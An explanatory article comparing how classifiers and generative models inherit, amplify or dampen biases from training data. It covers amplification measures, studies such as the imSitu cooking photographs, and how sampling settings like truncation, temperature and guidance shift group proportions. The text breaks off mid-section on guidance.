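# Bias in generative models and in classical machine-learning models: what each inherits from its training data

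## What does it mean for a model to inherit bias from its data?

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data that developers collect, such as past loan records, captioned photographs or text from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well on that data. If the data has a skew, which researchers call dataset bias, the finished model usually carries some trace of it. For example, the data may include few women among its photographs of engineers. The model's output can be just as skewed as the data, more skewed or less skewed, depending on the kind of model, how people use it and what they compare the output with.

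Researchers first studied inherited bias in models that classify and score things. It has since come up again in models that generate text and images, where it is harder to measure.

### Two families of model

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict a label or score for an input. The input might be a loan application and the label "repaid" or "defaulted". *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) lists the typical uses: ranking job applicants, pricing credit, and estimating whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient has a disease. Some classifiers are simple formulas that add up weighted features of the input, and others are deep neural networks that work on raw images. A generative model instead learns to produce new data that resembles its training data.

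Let X be the data (photographs, for example) and Y the labels. According to Google's *Background*, a page for software developers, a model that discriminates between kinds of data captures p(Y | X), the probability of a label given an input. A generative model captures p(X, Y), the probability of inputs and labels together, or just p(X) where there are no labels. Since p(Y | X) = p(X, Y) / p(X), a model that captures p(X, Y) can also classify, by checking which label makes the input most likely. A model used this way is called a generative classifier.

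This matters for bias. Hand a classifier a photograph, and the person in it already has a face, a gender and clothes; the model only has to output "engineer" or "not engineer". Nothing in p(Y | X) records how common women are among the photographs. A text-to-image model starts with no photograph at all. Its prompt may be "a photo of an engineer", with no word about gender, and every picture it draws has to show somebody. So the make-up of the training data, which a classifier could in principle ignore, is part of the very thing a generative model is there to learn. (It does not follow that generative models inherit more. Classifiers have their own ways of picking up a skew, and generative models don't always learn their data faithfully.)

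This research often studies three types of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One makes images, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that the training algorithm has added to images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, and it writes by repeating this prediction.

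Bias can enter a text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion, a widely studied diffusion model, through any of several parts. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a central network that does the denoising, and a compression model that lets the central network work on a smaller version of the image. The encoder has often already been trained on web data, and if it associates "doctor" with men, it narrows the range of images before denoising begins. Compression may discard details that were rare in the data, such as particular skin tones.

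Most large generative models start with pretraining, a very long stage of training on a huge, general collection of text or images. Developers of language models then add post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Many classifiers now also start from a pretrained network, so the two families are less distinct than they look from their formulas.

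### Who appears, and what they appear with

Part of the skew in a dataset comes from the world and part from the way people record it. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of expensive cars. These cars are more common in rich neighbourhoods, and manufacturers and owners also post pictures of them in front of landmarks and fine scenery. A model trained on web images therefore learns from data that exaggerates the real link between expensive cars and attractive surroundings.

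Training data can be skewed in two ways. Some groups appear more often than others, and groups differ in what they appear with, such as jobs, places and words in the caption. A collection with as many women as men can still show the women as nurses and the men as engineers, so balancing the numbers does not by itself balance the associations.

LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, has both forms of bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) detected people in the images and used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million of them by perceived gender or race. Of the people they found, about 42% were labelled male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% were labelled White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. The classifier could not determine race for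 more than half.

To measure associations, the team took 63 crime-related words and selected the images whose captions contained them. The share of men in those images was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the usual level. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less than expected. The race figures call for more caution than the gender figures because two people who labelled a sample by hand often disagreed about race, about as much as the classifier disagreed with them. Still, it is hard to explain a tripling by that kind of noise alone.

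Some associations in training data reflect the task, and others are accidents of how the data was collected. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe systems that recognise a person across several cameras and do well just by matching clothes, which fails when the person changes clothes. This is a spurious correlation, because clothing goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. Gender and hair colour in photographs of celebrities are a common test case. Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that when the attribute and the label really depend on each other, making predictions independent of the attribute must reduce accuracy. When the link is spurious, a model free of bias should perform just as well on the task.

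### Unequal decisions and unequal portrayal

A skewed model can harm some people by making worse decisions about them, as when a lender's classifier turns down more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. Researchers call this an allocative or distributive harm because it affects who gets money, jobs or care. A model can also harm people by how it portrays them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses a definition in which a system causes representational harm when it shows some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. The paper also argues that researchers often define such harms too loosely, and so fail to measure what they intend to.

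Harm of the second sort often can't be traced to a single output. One picture of a male engineer harms nobody, but a thousand pictures of engineers with only a hundred women among them can, and the imbalance is visible only when the pictures are counted. In other cases, a single output is offensive. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, and that Google, after years without a remedy, switched off the recognition of primates altogether.

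There is some evidence that the way images portray people affects what viewers believe about the real world. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the rise of images online significantly worsens gender bias, and Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common groups are in the real world. Much of this evidence concerns images found online rather than images made by a model, so applying it to generated images requires a further inference, though not a large one.

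Classifiers tend to produce unequal decisions and generative models unequal portrayal, but either can cause both kinds of harm. Engelmann and Susser emphasize the difference between a credit model, which represents a person within one narrow frame, and a chatbot, which can describe any group to anyone in any context. However, the Google Photos system was a classifier that caused a harm of portrayal, and a language model that ranks job applicants makes decisions. *Back to the Communities* (2025) also lists quality-of-service harms, where a system works well for one group and poorly for others. These fit neither category well, and both families of model can cause them.

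### Reproduction, amplification and dampening

Suppose that women make up 25% of the engineers in a model's training images. If about 25% of the engineers it generates are women, the model reproduces the skew. If 10% are, the model amplifies the skew, and if 40% are, it reduces the skew. The 25% and 10% figures come from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), which compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with the web images it learned from.

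Their measure, which follows earlier work on classifiers, is short. Let G be the percentage of women among the generated engineers and T the percentage in the training images. Then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For the engineers this gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. A positive result means amplification, zero means reproduction and a negative result means dampening. However, the formula would also return zero if women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data and 75% of the generated ones, even though the skew had reversed. Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out of their analysis for this reason.

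The same calculation works for a classifier. If women are a quarter of the engineers in both its training data and the new photographs it sorts, but only 10% of the people it labels "engineer", it has amplified the skew by the same 15 points. This can happen when the model relies on gender to predict the job.

Which images count as "the engineers in the training images" depends on the captions one includes, and Seshadri and colleagues found that this choice changes the result. The 15 points therefore illustrate the measure and are not yet a finding about Stable Diffusion. Amplification also need not be a fixed property of a trained model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept diffusion models fixed, changed only the settings of the sampling procedure that turns noise into a picture, and found that bias rose or fell depending on the settings.

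Developers can also change a model's output without changing the model. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite this as an example of a patch. Someone who counted the pictures would have recorded dampening, even though the association inside the model had not changed.

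### Compared with what?

The training data used for comparison so far is one of several possible reference distributions. An auditor may instead compare the output with equal shares for each group, on the view that a prompt that names no gender should not favour one, or with real-world statistics, on the view that pictures should show the world as it is. Smith and colleagues find both targets in research on image generators, under the names demographic parity and proportional representation.

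The real-world figures for American engineers come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2025, women held 19.3% of jobs in architecture and engineering. The table compares three possible outputs of an image generator with the three references.

| Women among generated engineers | Equal shares (50%) | Training images (25%) | US architecture and engineering jobs (19.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points below | amplification | 9.3 points below |
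| 25% | 25 points below | reproduction | 5.7 points above |
| 50% | equal | dampening | 30.7 points above |

In the middle row, women make up 25% of the people the generator draws. That is well below an equal share, exactly the same as the share in its training data, and higher than the share in the American workforce.

The workforce data also don't provide a single figure for comparison, because the Bureau's table has no row for plain "engineer". In 2025, women were 10.1% of electrical and electronics engineers, 11.2% of mechanical engineers, 21.8% of civil engineers and 24.9% of chemical engineers. A generator that draws 10% women almost exactly matches the figure for electrical and electronics engineers, but for chemical engineers it shows women at less than half their actual share. These figures also cover only one country, while the training images come from the web at large.

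As Seshadri and colleagues point out, the choice of reference determines what a comparison measures. Comparing a model's outputs with its training data shows how the model reproduced or changed the patterns in that data. Comparing them with the workforce shows how far the data and model together depart from reality, but cannot by itself show whether the gap comes from the data or the model. The training data is therefore the natural reference for studying inheritance, though it may well be the wrong one for studying harm.

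Faithful reproduction can itself be unwanted. A model that copies a 25% share of women from its data has zero amplification and still draws three men for every woman. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that removing only the amplification leaves the bias at the level of the training set. Engelmann and Susser object to using accuracy as the standard. They argue that many social groups have no stable, agreed description, that it is unclear who would have the authority to give one, and that a perfectly accurate picture can still help keep a group in a low position. They would rather ask whether a portrayal makes it harder for people to take part in society as equals. That question is reasonable, but it does not yield a number, so most measurements in this field still use one of the three references.

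Developers who pick a target still have to work out how to reach it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator meant to match the official share of women in each profession. They write that matching the training data to those shares is not enough, and that no known training method reliably gives the desired result.

### Why the two families are hard to compare

A hiring classifier and an image generator differ in almost every way, including their training data. The classifier may have learned from one company's labelled records, and the generator from hundreds of millions of web images that nobody labelled by hand. If the generator turns out more skewed, the cause may be the way it learns or the data it learned from.

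The tasks also differ. A classifier has one task, usually with a right answer, so an auditor can count its errors for each group. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) contrasts this with generative models, which serve many purposes and can respond differently to the same prompt. Two people may also judge the same output in opposite ways.

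The two kinds of model also differ in their output. A refused loan is a loss to a particular person, but Truong and colleagues see no such clear link between a piece of generated content and who gains or loses by it. A gap in loan approvals and a shortage of women in generated pictures can both be given as percentages, but there is no way to convert one into the other, so ranking one model as "more biased" on such figures would mean very little.

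A fair comparison of the two kinds of model has to hold something constant. Researchers can train both on the same data, test both on the same decision, or trace a single open dataset through to the output of the models trained on it. Each design has limitations, because the shared datasets tend to be small and artificial, and the large open ones are mostly used to train generative models. Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked studies that quantitatively connect imbalances in data to biases in models throughout training.

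## Why do classifiers exaggerate patterns in their training data?

Classifiers' mistakes often don't cancel out, so the proportions in their predictions differ from those in the training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using photographs of everyday activities, and later work has found several separate causes.

### The cooking photographs

The photographs came from imSitu, a collection in which each picture has labels for the activity and for the people and things that take part in it, such as the cook and the tool. Zhao and colleagues kept 212 activities that people do, with about 60,000 photographs. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men and 67% were women. The trained model then labelled photographs it had not seen before, and among those it labelled as cooking, only 16% of the cooks were men. Women's share had risen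 from 67% to 84%. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% instead. Those are roughly the gaps between women's share and men's, before and after.)

Some activities shifted further. Men were 40% of the people "serving" in the training data but 12% in the predictions, while their share of the people "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. Averaged over all activities, the model exaggerated the skew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where one gender already made up more than 70%. A second model, which recognised 66 kinds of object in the MS-COCO photograph collection, exaggerated the skew by 3.6 points on average. However, the effect appeared for only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

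Both models predicted the person's gender together with the activity or object, using links between the labels. Such a model can use the fact that a picture shows cooking to predict that a half-hidden tool is a spatula, and also that a half-hidden cook is a woman.

### Having to choose one label

Suppose 100 cooking photographs are too blurred to show the cook's gender, and 67 of the cooks are women. A well-calibrated classifier, meaning one whose predictions at 67% probability are right 67% of the time, assigns "woman" a probability of 67% on every photograph. But if it must output one label per photograph and picks the likelier one, it outputs "woman" 100 times. The share of women rises from 67% in the photographs to 100% in the labels, even though the classifier's probabilities match the data.

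This behaviour increases accuracy. Answering "woman" every time is correct for 67 of the 100 photographs. Choosing "woman" at random 67% of the time would preserve the proportions but be correct for only about 56 photographs (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). Real collections mix clear and unclear pictures. If half the cooking photographs showed the cook clearly, the classifier would label 33.5% + 50% = 83.5% of the cooks as women. This is close to the 84% in imSitu, though the half-and-half split is only an assumption.

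Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, tested how much of the effect comes from the forced choice. They trained a model on imSitu and compared its final labels with the probabilities behind them. The labels amplified the skew by 9.7 points on average and the probabilities by 3.2. They then adjusted the probabilities until the amplification in them was close to zero, and the labels still amplified by 6.7 points. Both comparisons attribute about two thirds of the effect to the forced choice. The rest was already in the probabilities, perhaps because the model had overfitted and become too sure of itself, as Jia and colleagues suspect. (A generative model that samples from its probabilities doesn't have to take the likeliest option each time.)

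Better training can't always remove this kind of amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the best possible classifier in a simple case, where the features follow bell curves with a different average for each label. If 75% of the examples have one label and the two averages are half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier predicts the common label about 99% of the time. The features carry so little information that the label's overall frequency is a better guide, and predicting the common label less often would make the classifier less accurate.

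### Measuring amplification in one direction

Zhao and colleagues measured how men's and women's shares changed among the photographs with a given label. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure:

- It counts only groups whose share exceeds an equal split. In a constructed example with three groups, a model exaggerates the pattern for two of them as far as possible, and the measure still returns zero.
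- It ignores how common each group is overall. MS-COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men are 56% of the people in photographs with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as a male object, although men are rarer there than in the collection as a whole. The model strengthened the link between women and ovens, and the measure recorded dampening.
- It mixes two directions. Men's share of the people in keyboard photographs rose from 70% to 83%. Yet the model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The rise came from labelling too many people near keyboards as men.

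Their replacement gives each direction its own figure. For A→T, in which a person's group (the attribute A) affects the predicted label (the task T), the formula is

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1 / (|A| × |T|) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

where the sum runs over every group a and every label t, and

Δ = P(model predicts t | group a) − P(t | group a)

y = 1 if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise

Δ is the change in how often group a gets label t, and y indicates whether the group and the label occur together more often in the data than by chance. A rise counts as amplification if they do. Otherwise, the sign flips so that a fall counts. Dividing by the number of groups times the number of labels turns the sum into an average.

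For example, a dataset might have two groups of equal size, with 60% of the first and 40% of the second labeled "positive". A model trained on it might predict "positive" for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

| Group | Positive in the data | Predicted positive | Δ | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% | +0.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Second | 40% | 30% | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

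The first group has y = 1 because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The contributions add up to 0.2, and dividing by two gives 0.1. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions without dividing, which gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the same model. Figures for "bias amplification" from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two only because some papers divide and others don't.

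The choice of cut-off matters even more. On MS-COCO, the 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off to make the two rates match, amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Some objects may still have shown amplification, since the old measure has the faults listed above, but most of the average effect in MS-COCO seems to have come from a badly placed cut-off.

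They also trained a new model on MS-COCO with a calibrated cut-off. Amplification from gender to object was 0.0009, too small to distinguish from zero, while amplification from object to gender was 0.0267. So the person's gender hardly affected which objects the model found, but the objects did affect which gender it assigned. Amplification from object to gender is the closer parallel to a text-to-image prompt that names only a job.

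*DPA* (2024) shows that the measure always returns zero when the training data is balanced, even if the model's predictions differ between groups. If both groups are 50% positive in the training data and the model predicts positive for 70% of one and 30% of the other, y is 0 for both groups, so the changes of +20 and −20 percentage points cancel.

Wang and Russakovsky also examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly all cut-offs. But at all realistic cut-offs, the rate at which it wrongly rated people as high risk differed greatly by race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that such models are more biased than their training data. Its reasoning is that rearrest is a biased stand-in for risk, so a model that maximises accuracy in predicting rearrest treats traits that correlate with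 being Black as signs of risk. According to the paper, the same is likely to be true of most models that make decisions from biased outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero amplification found for COMPAS unless the two works use "bias" in different senses.

### Controlled experiments

Researchers can't vary one cause at a time in photographs of people, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard collections of small images, such as clothes, animals and vehicles, and randomly labeled half of the categories "positive" and half "negative". They then inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, to form one group and left the rest normal to form the other. A network can tell the two groups apart with 100% accuracy on the clothing images and 96% on CIFAR-100, a collection with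 100 categories.

The researchers controlled the skew with a parameter ε, inverting each positive image with probability ½ − ε and each negative image with probability ½ + ε. At ε = 0 the inversion carries no information about the label, and at ε = ½ it determines the label completely. The example above, with rates of 60% and 40%, uses ε = 0.1. Wang and Russakovsky had found that retraining a model from a different random start changes its amplification much more than its accuracy, so in most experiments Hall and colleagues averaged over 20 random assignments of categories to labels.

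The first experiment varied the skew, ε. Amplification rose with ε over most of the range, then fell as ε approached ½, because a model can't exaggerate a pattern that is already complete. On CIFAR-100, the models even dampened the skew at ε = ½, probably because they sometimes failed to recognise an inverted image. The measure is always zero at ε = 0 because of how it is defined, so that result is uninformative.

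The study varied model capacity by changing the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. Amplification was high for the weakest models, lowest in between, and higher again for the strongest. The study suggests that a weak model relies on the inversion because it is easiest to detect, while a strong model detects both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. The weight decay that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would miss the least biased setting.

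Amplification was low with very small training sets, rose as they grew, and then fell again, while accuracy improved throughout. With very few examples, the models probably learned accidental patterns and never learned the skew well enough to exaggerate it. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence. The two rose together among the larger models, but among the smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

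Amplification also changed a lot during training. It was strongest early on, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly again near the end. The models soon did well on images that fitted the skew and only slowly learned the exceptions. Hall and colleagues tested whether this was because inversion is easy to see. They swapped the roles, so that the models had to predict inversion and the object defined the group. The models then dampened the skew early in training instead of amplifying it.

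This suggested that amplification depended on the relative ease of the two tasks, so a last experiment varied that directly. Each image blended two photographs, one setting the label and the other the group. When the group photograph was faint, the models dampened the skew. As it became more visible than the label photograph, amplification rose and eventually became positive.

Of the six results, this one is probably the most relevant to photographs of people, where gender is often easier to see than the activity. It is also awkward for developers, who may have to build a model that predicts gender or race to find out how easily a model can recognise a group. The experiments used only two labels, two groups and small images, and several of the explanations are conjectures.

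### Many weak clues

Leino and colleagues found another cause, which can operate even when the labels are perfectly balanced. When training data is scarce, gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's internal numbers, tends to give too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the label. If most of these features point towards one label, the errors add up instead of roughly cancelling, and the model predicts that label too often.

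Leino and colleagues ran a synthetic test with two equally common labels and 1,000 weak features, almost all favouring the same label. The model predicted that label 24 percentage points too often. A deep network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were labelled "attractive" gave that label 7.7 points too often. Removing the weak features cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. So this part of the amplification can be removed without losing accuracy, unlike the part that comes from choosing the likelier label. However, the study measured how often the model predicted each label overall and did not compare social groups.

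### Later tests

Most of these results are several years old, and they concern classifiers only. Newer work supports some of them, usually with different measures.

The finding about training time has held up best. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the total training error into majority and minority parts. If the minority is very small, almost any step that reduces the total also reduces the majority's part. The model therefore first approaches roughly the solution it would reach without the minority, and adjusts to the minority only later. In US census data where high-income women made up 3% of the examples, a classifier needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them than to reach 90% overall. The delay also appeared with decision trees, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

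Larger models needed less extra training in these experiments. When one image category had only 1% of its usual examples, the smallest network needed 450% more training and the largest needed 145% more. This matches the left side of the V, but the results show no sign of the rise on the right. However, Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the training images, where any harm from an oversized model would hardly show. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes simple linear models mathematically and predicts that there may be a best training time or penalty strength for avoiding amplification. The paper defines amplification by gaps in error between groups, so its theory supports the 2022 results only indirectly.

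Evidence from much larger models also suggests that increasing size alone does not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with captions, using them as classifiers. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. The paper also measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where a model does worst. On average, the larger models scored 0.6 points lower on this measure in a test of celebrities' hair colour and 4.2 points lower in a test with two misleading cues, although about half of the comparisons on the second test showed a gain.

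Training data mattered more. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on both tests. On the test with two cues, models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the models.

How strongly a classifier picks up a skew also depends on the type of skew. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) made skewed versions of a collection of faces labelled by emotion and trained a classifier on each. When a group was over-represented in one emotion, such as women among the happy faces, the skew carried over into the predictions more strongly than when a group was over-represented in the whole collection. They warn that current measures may simply be worse at detecting the effects of the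 second type.

The two types can also combine. Wang and colleagues studied automatic scoring of school science answers, where high-scoring answers from students still learning English made up less than 1% of the training data. With so few examples, a model can treat fluent phrasing as a sign of science knowledge. It then scores good answers from English learners too low and weak answers from other students too high, and both errors widen the score gap between the two groups.

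Zhao and colleagues published their cooking example five years before Stable Diffusion was released, so amplification was known in classifiers before generative models were in common use. Finding it in an image generator is therefore not enough to show that generative models inherit more bias.

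## Why would a generative model depart from the data it learned to copy?

If a generative model has learned its data perfectly and draws its output at random from what it has learned, it reproduces the data's proportions. Suppose men make up 75% of the engineers in the training images and women 25%. Each picture of an engineer that the model generates then has a 75% chance of showing a man, so about 750 of every 1,000 show men. Chance typically moves that number by only about 14.

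Training pushes a generative model towards the right proportions. Many of these models, including language models, learn by maximising the average log-probability of the training examples. If the model gives men a share q, the part of that average that depends on q is

0.75 × log q + 0.25 × log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.75. A model that drew only men would give every picture of a woman a probability of zero, and its average would drop to minus infinity. Many classifiers train on a similar objective, and their probabilities can be just as accurate. The difference comes at the last step. The generator draws at random, while a classifier that picks the top label exaggerates the majority, as with the cooking photographs.

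Amplification in a generator therefore needs a cause. The model may fit its data badly, or its user may choose sampling settings that change the output without any retraining. (A mismatch between training captions and prompts can also look like amplification, but that is a problem of comparison.)

### How diffusion models learn proportions

For each level of noise, diffusion models learn the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable, rather than learning probabilities directly. It isn't obvious that these directions carry any information about the proportions of different kinds of image in the data. In a dataset of handwritten ones and eights, for example, the direction near a clean picture of a one is almost the same whether ones make up 10% of the data or 90%.

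Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* how the models learn the proportions anyway. With enough noise, ones and eights overlap, and where they do, the direction depends on which digit is more common. Training covers every noise level, so the model learns the proportions at the intermediate ones. In a test with 40% ones and 60% eights, the generated digits matched the true mix with a relative error of 1%, or less than half a percentage point.

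Dennehy and colleagues then changed the noise schedule, which determines how much noise remains at each step, so that the informative noise levels took up less of the process. The relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, while the individual digits looked about as good as before. In a simpler simulation, they replaced the trained network with the exact mathematical answer and took only 100 steps, and poor schedules still distorted the mix. A sampler that takes coarse steps can get the proportions wrong even with a perfect model, and looking at single images would not reveal the error.

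### Imperfect fit

To measure how much a trained model shifts proportions by itself, researchers need to remove prompts and guidance. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using diffusion models and BigGAN, a well-known GAN. They trained the models on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. The models then generated images like those in the collection, 10,000 at a time. An attribute classifier, which labels images automatically, counted how many generated images and how many held-out real photographs had each attribute, such as eyeglasses or a smile.

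For clear-cut attributes, the shares in the large diffusion model's output differed from those in the real photographs by an average of 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. These attributes included eyeglasses, hats, baldness and gender as the dataset labels it. For attributes that come in degrees, such as "smiling", "young" or "big nose", the average difference never fell below 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 on DeepFashion. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the models amplified or dampened a skew.

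Much of the gap between the two groups of attributes comes from the way the classifier counts. It gives each image a score and labels the image "smiling" if the score exceeds a cut-off. If all the scores in the generated images move up by a small amount δ, the measured share changes by roughly

δ × (density of images at the cut-off)

Suppose δ is 0.2. With a density of 0.15 at the cut-off, the share of "smiling" images changes by 3 percentage points. With a density of 0.01, it changes by only 0.2 points, although the images have changed by the same amount. The density is higher for smiling than for glasses because many people are halfway to a smile, while few are halfway between wearing glasses and not wearing them. Zhang and colleagues used a density of 0.01 to separate the two groups of attributes. When they switched to another classifier, three attributes, including blond hair, changed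 groups. Two human labellers also often disagreed on most of the attributes in the high-density group.

BigGAN and a smaller diffusion model both shifted the attributes more than the large diffusion model did, although BigGAN's images scored about as well as the large model's on a general measure of quality and variety. During training, the checkpoint with the best images was not always the one closest to the data's proportions. The small shifts may slightly understate the bias, because the team chose the less biased of two sampling procedures.

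Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, found much larger shifts on the same celebrity photographs (CelebA), again without prompts. Women make up 58.3% of the dataset. They trained diffusion models with different numbers of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form, and generated 10,000 images.

| Encoding blocks | Women among generated faces | Change from the data (58.3%) |
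|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% | +1.4 points |
| 3 | 60.8% | +2.5 points |
| 4 | 62.8% | +4.5 points |
| 5 | 69.6% | +11.3 points |
| 6 | 71.2% | +12.8 points |

A deeper network usually has more parameters, so Hakemi and colleagues trained a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one. Women made up 59.2% of the images it generated, which suggests that depth rather than size caused the shift. The same pattern appeared with sixes and nines mixed in ratios from 60:40 to 90:10. Hakemi and colleagues explain it by comparing the model to a method that labels a new example by a vote among similar ones. The more abstract the representation, the more training images take part in the vote, and the more often the majority wins. Some theory supports this analogy, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experimental evidence that depth matters.

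Zhang and colleagues changed the width of their networks, while Hakemi and colleagues changed the depth, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, even though one team found a shift of about one point and the other nearly 13. A shallow or well-built diffusion model can apparently stay close to its data, but a poorly chosen design can amplify a skew considerably before anyone changes a sampling setting.

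### Lost variety in GANs

GANs have an older problem, called mode collapse, in which some kinds of training image are missing from the output. The generating network is trained only to produce images that a second network classifies as real, and this objective doesn't directly penalise it for leaving something out. A GAN could in principle produce convincing images of male engineers and none of female engineers, even if the training data included women.

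*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) tested whether this happens with race. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a leading GAN for faces at the time, on three sets of 12,000 faces. The sets were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, and the rest of the faces were white. They also studied a model trained on FFHQ, a popular collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr, in which annotators perceived 69% of people as white and 4% as Black. Annotators then labelled 1,000 images from each generator.

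In all four cases, the share in the training data fell within the margin of error of the share in the output, so the GANs reproduced the imbalance with no detectable change. But with 1,000 images and a share of 20%, that margin is about 2.5 points either way, which is too wide to detect shifts as small as those Zhang and colleagues later measured.

Maluleke and colleagues found that the racial makeup of the generated faces changed when they used truncation, a common way to make GAN images look better. A GAN makes each image from a random internal code, and truncation moves the code towards the average one, which makes faces more typical and reduces flaws. At a truncation level of 0.5, halfway to the average, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ model fell from 4% to 0%. In the model trained on 80% Black faces, truncation made Black faces even more common, so it favoured whichever group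 was in the majority. Raters preferred the truncated FFHQ images to the ordinary ones in 58.7% of comparisons, which gives developers a reason to use the setting. The team suggested checking whether guidance has the same effect in diffusion models.

### Temperature

Language models have a similar setting, called temperature. The sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes likely options even more likely.

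Suppose a language model is about to write a pronoun for an engineer, with a probability of 75% for "he" and 25% for "she". At a temperature of 0.7, the power is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43:

- "he": 0.75^1.43 ≈ 0.663
- "she": 0.25^1.43 ≈ 0.138

Dividing each by their sum, 0.801, gives about 83% and 17%. The odds of "he" have risen from 3:1 to almost 5:1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "he" approaches 100%, and the language model behaves like the classifier that always picks the most likely label.

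Temperature acts on single words, though, and a group's share may be spread over many of them. Suppose the model is choosing a first name instead, with ten male names at 7.5% each and one female name at 25%. The totals are still 75% and 25%, but the female name is the most likely single option. At a temperature of 0.7, its share rises to about 36%, so the same setting that amplified the skew in pronouns reduces it in names. A low temperature favours common outputs, which usually, but not always, belong to the majority group.

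### Guidance

Without guidance, images from text-to-image diffusion models tend to look incoherent and ignore parts of the prompt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the version of guidance that most image generators now use. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it. The sampler takes the prediction with the prompt and adds w times the difference between the two, where w is the guidance strength. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that match the prompt from images in general. Ho and Salimans present guidance as a way to trade variety for quality and compare it to low-temperature sampling and truncation.

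In the ideal case, guidance weights each group by

p(group given prompt)^(1+w) × p(group)^(−w)

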